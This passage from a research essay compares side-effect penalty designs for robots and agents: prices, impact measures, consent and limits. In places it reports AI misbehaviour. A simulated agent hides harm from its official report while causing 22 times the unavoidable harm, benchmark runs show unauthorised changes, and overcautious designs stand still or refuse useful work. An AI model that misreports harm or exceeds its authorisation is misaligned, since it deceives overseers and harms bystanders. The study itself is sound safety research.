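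When Chen's system deducts $540 from an agent's budget, it reduces how much risk the agent may still take but doesn't pay the victim. The operator could back the budget with real money, and the system's records could help settle a claim, but Chen's experiments end before anyone makes one. Bindschaedler and colleagues' bonded scheme comes closer to compensation because the bond can be used to pay the people harmed.

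The evidence supports parts of the compensability test by showing that software can price actions in advance, add up the prices of small ones and stop when a budget runs out. The evidence also shows that an agent with a large budget will sometimes use it to do damage. But none of these studies compared a predicted payment with what a victim would have accepted, or checked whether anyone was as well off after a compensating action as before the harm. SABench would be a convenient place to start because it recorded 337 runs with unauthorised changes. Researchers could ask people in the position of the affected colleagues and customers how much compensation they would want in each case.

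Outside an experiment, the victims would also need a way to complain. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents for signs of controls over what agents do. The agents' use of tools was clearly visible in 40 of them, and a monitoring record in 37. A way to recover from a wrong action was clearly visible in only two, and a way for people to challenge an action in only one. Shi and DiFranzo chose sources with a lot of technical detail, so the sample isn't representative, and companies may have procedures they don't publish. But a stranger who loses a place in a queue can't use an unpublished procedure, and may never learn that an agent was responsible.

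## How should a side-effect penalty use prices?

A designer who has a price for each harm and a measure of impact can combine them in several ways. The choice affects which harms a robot will cause for a large enough reward and how often it refuses to do anything useful.

### Four designs

Let *u*(*a*) be what an act *a* is worth to the robot's owner, in dollars. Let *C*(*a*) be the total payment that would leave everyone affected no worse off (the expected payment, if the harm is uncertain). *R*(*a*) is the measured impact, and a weight μ converts it into dollars. In three of the designs, the robot simply picks the act with the highest score:

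- Price alone: *u*(*a*) − *C*(*a*)
- Impact penalty alone: *u*(*a*) − μ*R*(*a*)
- Sum: *u*(*a*) − *C*(*a*) − μ*R*(*a*)

The compensability test used a budget instead of a charge, so it let the robot break a $40 vase to save ten seconds. With a charge, the robot breaks the vase only if doing so is worth more than $40.

The remaining design is an ordered rule, which sets conditions before it compares benefits with prices:

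$$\max_a\; u(a)-C(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad N(a)\subseteq Y(a),\quad R(a)\le r,\quad M(a)\le F.$$

*N*(*a*) is the set of people whose consent the act needs, and *Y*(*a*) is the set of people who have given it. *r* is the limit on how many options the act may destroy. *M*(*a*) is the most the owner could have to pay if things went badly, and *F* is the money the owner has already secured through a bond or insurance.

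The robot checks the conditions from left to right. It drops an act or refers it to a person if the act needs consent that someone has not given, or if it would destroy too many options. It then rules out acts whose possible damage the secured funds would not cover, and chooses among the rest by weighing benefit against price. If a family specifically asks the robot to burn their letters, losing them is the task, not a side effect, so *r* does not apply.

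The order of the checks affects what the robot does about an act that fails, but not which acts pass, because an act has to meet every condition. A robot that checked the money condition first might buy insurance for crossing a garden whose owner had already refused permission.

This rule is an untested proposal. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) suggests a similar structure for advanced AI systems. The system first filters out acts that break certain constraints, which may include consent, legality and the protection of third parties. It then optimises softer preferences, such as helpfulness, among the remaining acts.

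### The four errands again

Suppose the short path saves ten seconds, worth 5 cents, and the family would accept $500 for its letters. The designer measures impact by undiscounted relative reachability and leaves the purse out of the state, so the replaceable vase scores 0 and the letters score 0.5. A fire would make nearly every state unreachable, so a 1 in 100,000 risk of fire scores about 0.00001. Let μ be $2,000 per unit of impact and *r* be 0.1. Suppose also that the designer does not require consent for the fire risk, since the robot can't ask a whole street before every errand.

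The table gives the amount that the short path would have to be worth before the robot took it.

| | Price alone | Impact penalty alone | Sum | Ordered rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | $40 | Any amount | $40 | $40 if the neighbour has agreed to accept replacements; otherwise the robot asks |
| Letters | $500 | $1,000 | $1,500 | No amount, unless the family agrees to the loss |
| Garden | Any amount | Any amount | Any amount | No amount, unless the neighbour agrees |
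| Fire | $500 | 2 cents | $500.02 | $500, and only with $50 million of cover |

A robot with only an impact penalty would break the vase, cross the garden and risk the fire to save 5 cents. A robot with only prices would cross the garden but do neither of the other two, and adding an impact penalty would change none of these decisions. The penalty helps when a price is missing. If the designer forgot to price the letters, a robot with only prices would burn them to save 5 cents, while a robot with both prices and the penalty would still need a gain of $1,000 to burn them.

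The ordered rule gives the best results here, but the comparison favours it because somebody has already told the robot that crossing the garden needs consent.

### Enough reward buys any harm

The sum works well when little is at stake. Suppose instead that a customer will pay $5,000 if the box arrives on time. The short path burns the letters but gets there on time. The long path arrives late, earns $5 and scuffs some floors, for an impact of 0.04. The robot can also stand still. The scores are

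$$\text{short: } 5{,}000-500-0.5\mu,\qquad \text{long: } 5-0.04\mu,\qquad \text{still: } 0.$$

The robot stands still if μ is above 9,000 and burns the letters if it is below 9,000. No value of μ makes it take the long path, because μ would have to be both below 125 (for the long path to beat standing still) and above about 9,770 (for it to beat the short path).

A designer who lowered the weight gradually would therefore never find a setting that was both safe and useful, however small the steps. Lindner and colleagues point out that a weight can replace a limit when both lead to the same best act, which sometimes happens. But in this example, the agent takes the long path under a limit of 0.1 on lost options, and no weight would lead it to do so.

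Nozick's complaint about unfair prices applies to burning the letters, since the family might have bargained for $2,000. An economist might still call burning them the right decision, because $5,000 is more than $500.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* gives a general version of the problem. Its simulated agent can earn 3 points by bringing someone water, or it can work on its own task instead. With a fixed penalty of 10 points for ignoring the person, the agent ignores them once its own task is worth more than 13 points. Raising the penalty to 1,000 only raises that threshold to 1,003, so no finite penalty is enough for every possible reward.

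The paper proves that if every act is worth between −*M* and *M* to the agent, a fixed penalty has to exceed 2*M*, because a forbidden act might be worth *M* when the only permitted one is worth −*M*. For a robot whose errands are worth between −$50 and $50, any penalty above $100 is enough.

Nayebi uses a similar gap between weights to rank low impact above the task, and ranks obeying people, keeping the off-switch working and telling the truth above both. The gap has to be large enough that even the smallest impact the designer wants to rule out outweighs the task. To outweigh a $100 swing in task value, an impact of 0.5 needs a weight above $200 per unit, but the fire risk of 0.00001 needs a weight above $10 million per unit. At that weight, the scuffed floors on the long path would add a $400,000 penalty, so the sum acts as a strict ordering and the robot stands still.

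### Strict ordering stops useful work

A robot that always puts low impact first will stand still rather than scuff a floor to deliver urgent medicine. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) supports ranking moral requirements in this way, but lists two difficulties. The agent has to interpret requirements such as "be harmless" in a particular situation, and it is often uncertain what its acts will do. In the paper's example, a robot may refuse to drive to fetch a coffee because of a higher-ranked rule against killing. Any drive carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that allowed no risk would never drive.

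The ordered rule uses limits to avoid this. Scuffing a floor has an impact of 0.04, which is within the limit of 0.1, so the robot can make the delivery. But any limit produces odd results near the boundary. The robot would accept an impact of 0.099 for a gain of $1 and reject 0.101 for a gain of $1 million. Referring acts above the limit to a person reduces this problem. Lindner and colleagues similarly suggest treating a high impact score as a sign that the designer should give feedback, especially when the task reward and the penalty conflict.

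The consent requirement needs an exception for emergencies such as a burning house. The designer could leave *N*(*a*) empty when a life is in danger and there is no time to ask.

#### Putting the task first

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, reverse the order. Their agent puts its task first and then reduces side effects as far as it can without losing more than a fixed amount of task reward, called the slack. If *V*\* is the best expected task reward and *V*<sup>π</sup> is what a plan π would earn, the agent solves

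$$\min_\pi\; \text{side-effect penalty}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^*-V^\pi\le\delta.$$

In one example, a robot dirties a rug by pushing a box across it. The algorithm finds the smallest slack δ that would keep the rug clean by solving the task normally, removing every action that causes a side effect, and solving it again. If pushing the box takes 20 seconds across the rug and 23 seconds around it, the slack has to be 3 seconds. If there is no clean route, the slack is infinite and the user has to choose a limit.

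The tests used simulated box-pushing and driving tasks on 15 × 15 grids. In the driving task, the agent could avoid splashing pedestrians by driving slowly through puddles. Side effects tended to fall as the slack grew, and the task took only slightly longer. The required slack was typically within 15% of the task's expected cost.

The agent will use all of its slack even for a tiny improvement, so it might spend an extra minute to avoid one speck of dirt. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that both absolute and relative slack can also stop an agent from finishing its task. For example, if waiting one step costs a robot 5 cents and it may give up 5 cents at every step, it can wait forever. Saisubramanian and colleagues allow each step only a fraction 1 − γ of the total slack, where γ is the discount factor. With a total of $1 and γ = 0.99,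 that is 1 cent per step, so this robot could not wait.

The larger problem for the running example is that the method puts the task first. If avoiding the letters costs $2 and the slack is $1, the robot burns them. Saisubramanian and colleagues intend their method only for side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical, such as a dirty rug. The method could therefore suit the last stage of the ordered rule, after the robot has ruled out acts like burning the letters.

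#### Putting the person affected first

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* uses a veto instead of a penalty, so the agent uses its own reward only to choose among acts that are acceptable for the person worst affected.

In one test, the researcher raised the reward for the agent's own task from 2 to 60. In all five runs, harm stayed at the level that no agent could have avoided. The agent also kept earning reward, so strictly ranking harm avoidance above the task doesn't always stop useful work. But the simulated world was unusually easy, because a harmless act was available in every situation except one, when someone needed water immediately and the only water was poisoned. In a house where every path scuffs a floor, an agent that counted scuffs as unacceptable would find no acceptable path. It would always choose the least harmful act, and its own task would matter only in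 a tie.

### What a designer would have to settle

#### Who sets the price

Saisubramanian and colleagues let the user's tolerance determine the penalty for a side effect. That is reasonable for the user's own rug, but the user has a reason to underprice the neighbour's vase. Under the ordered rule, people who can give consent name their own price. For accidents, an insurer or public body could set prices beforehand, starting with the replacement cost of goods that shops sell.

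The robot must not be able to influence the record of what it damaged. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* tested this by giving agents an extra action that hid harm from the official report. An agent that learned from the reports used this action on nearly every step and did 22 times the unavoidable amount of harm, while its reported harm was zero. An agent that learned from the affected person's actual condition did only the unavoidable harm. A designer should therefore base charges on the condition of the vase, not on whether anyone complained. This would fail if the robot could also fake its condition.

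#### Payment and repair

Compensating the victim should be a duty separate from the robot's penalty. The owner's bond can pay the neighbour automatically, without lowering the penalty or counting as further impact. If the payment cancelled the $40 penalty, the robot would have no reason to avoid the vase and would break it to save 5 cents.

The robot still needs a reason to repair damage where it can. The designer could use a deposit, like the one on a returnable bottle. The robot would lose $60 from its score for breaking the vase and get $20 back once the neighbour confirmed that a good replacement had arrived. It would then break the vase only for a gain of more than $40, and would have a reason to replace it afterwards. In general, if the robot loses *h* for the harm and gets back *q* for the repair, harming and then repairing raises its score only when the gain exceeds *h* − *q*. If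 *q* were larger than *h*, the robot could raise its score just by breaking vases and replacing them.

The consent condition protects better than the deposit against harms that the robot can foresee. If the robot knows beforehand that it needs permission to break the vase, it can't break it and pay later.

#### Many small harms

The limit on lost options, like the budget in the compensability test, has to cover a period such as a month as well as each errand. If the robot may destroy a tenth of the remaining options on every errand, only 12% could be left after 20 errands. The robot should therefore compare its total effect with a fixed baseline, such as how the house would be if the robot had done nothing all month.

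Impact penalties with fixed baselines gave an agent a reason to undo its own good work. A limit creates less of this incentive, since a robot well below the limit gains nothing by undoing anything. The incentive could return as the robot got close to the limit, so the designer would have to test the robot there.

#### Acts the robot cannot classify

Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh for a robot that is unsure which parts of its surroundings it may change. The robot first looks for a plan that leaves all the uncertain parts alone. If there isn't one, it asks a person which of those parts it may change. In a later version of the method, the robot stops work if it finds that side effects are unavoidable.

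The ordered rule could use the same procedure, except that stopping is sometimes dangerous. If the robot is carrying a hot pan and nobody answers, it still has to put the pan down somewhere. It could assume the worst about effects it doesn't understand, as the agent in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* does, and choose the least harmful act. People can also prevent some of these situations by rearranging the room, for example by putting the family's letters in a drawer. Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest changes like this, such as moving the rug, when the side effects prevented would be worse than the trouble of rearranging.

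An agent that classifies an act wrongly but confidently will not ask about it. The agent that brought water had learned that it could work on its own task for one step if the person could wait two steps. The researcher then added a second waiting person. The agent's classification accounted for only one person, so it still allowed the delay, although there was no longer time to serve both.

Researchers could test the four designs in the same simulated house, where some acts need consent and the robot does not know some of the prices. They would record uncompensated harm, finished tasks and requests for permission. The ordered rule would not be worth using if it prevented no more harm than a price alone, or if it made the robot ask so often that people approved every request without reading it.

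### Does this require knowing what people value?

Researchers hoped that impact measures would avoid having to teach an agent human values. The ordered rule seems to give up that advantage, because someone has to decide which acts need consent and which losses matter. A contributor to *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, an online discussion about AI safety, argues that dividing a problem into parts helps only if the parts are independent. Another contributor suspects that a good impact measure would need about as much human input as learning values directly, so a designer could do that instead.

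Impact penalties also need some knowledge of what people value. Victoria Krakovna, who helped develop relative reachability, said in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, that a useful impact measure probably can't ignore human values. She cited Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. This is harmless if the water is ordinary but may matter if it is special, and the robot can't tell which without knowing something about what people want. Naiff and Goel give a more extreme example, in which a tiny push on the Earth could move the planets so far over a billion years that killing everyone would look trivial when measured by displaced mass. Lindner and colleagues also conclude that current measures need some account of which effects are good or bad.

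A contributor to the online discussion suggests that an impact measure is worthwhile if it is easier to design than a method for learning values in general. The ordered rule may meet that standard in ordinary cases because the robot has to know less. It needs to know whether the neighbour has refused, which it can find out by asking, but not why, or how the neighbour ranks privacy against a tidy lawn. People can also inspect and correct a list of acts that need consent more easily than a single learned score for everything. Krakovna made a similar point about keeping the impact term separate from the rest of the reward.

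Even this limited knowledge can be hard to learn. In the experiments by Saisubramanian and colleagues, agents greatly reduced side effects after 500 questions about whether particular actions were acceptable. But when the description of the room left out what the floor was made of, the box-pushing agent had trouble learning to avoid the rug. Yes-or-no answers also did not show which side effects were worse, as prices would, so the agent did less well when some damage was unavoidable.

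The objection is strongest for acts whose status people dispute, such as humming at night or pointing a camera towards a neighbour's window. Laws and local customs settle some of these cases, but somebody has to judge the rest, since measuring physical change can't settle them.

The limit on lost options partly guards against gaps in the list. Amodei and colleagues argue that people have already arranged their surroundings roughly as they like them, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. A robot can therefore have good reason to check before destroying a bundle of old papers, even if nobody has told it that letters matter. But the limit does not cover harms that leave the robot's own options intact, such as locking a neighbour in a cellar. If the list omitted this harm, the price would prevent it only if the robot knew that the neighbour would refuse any sum.
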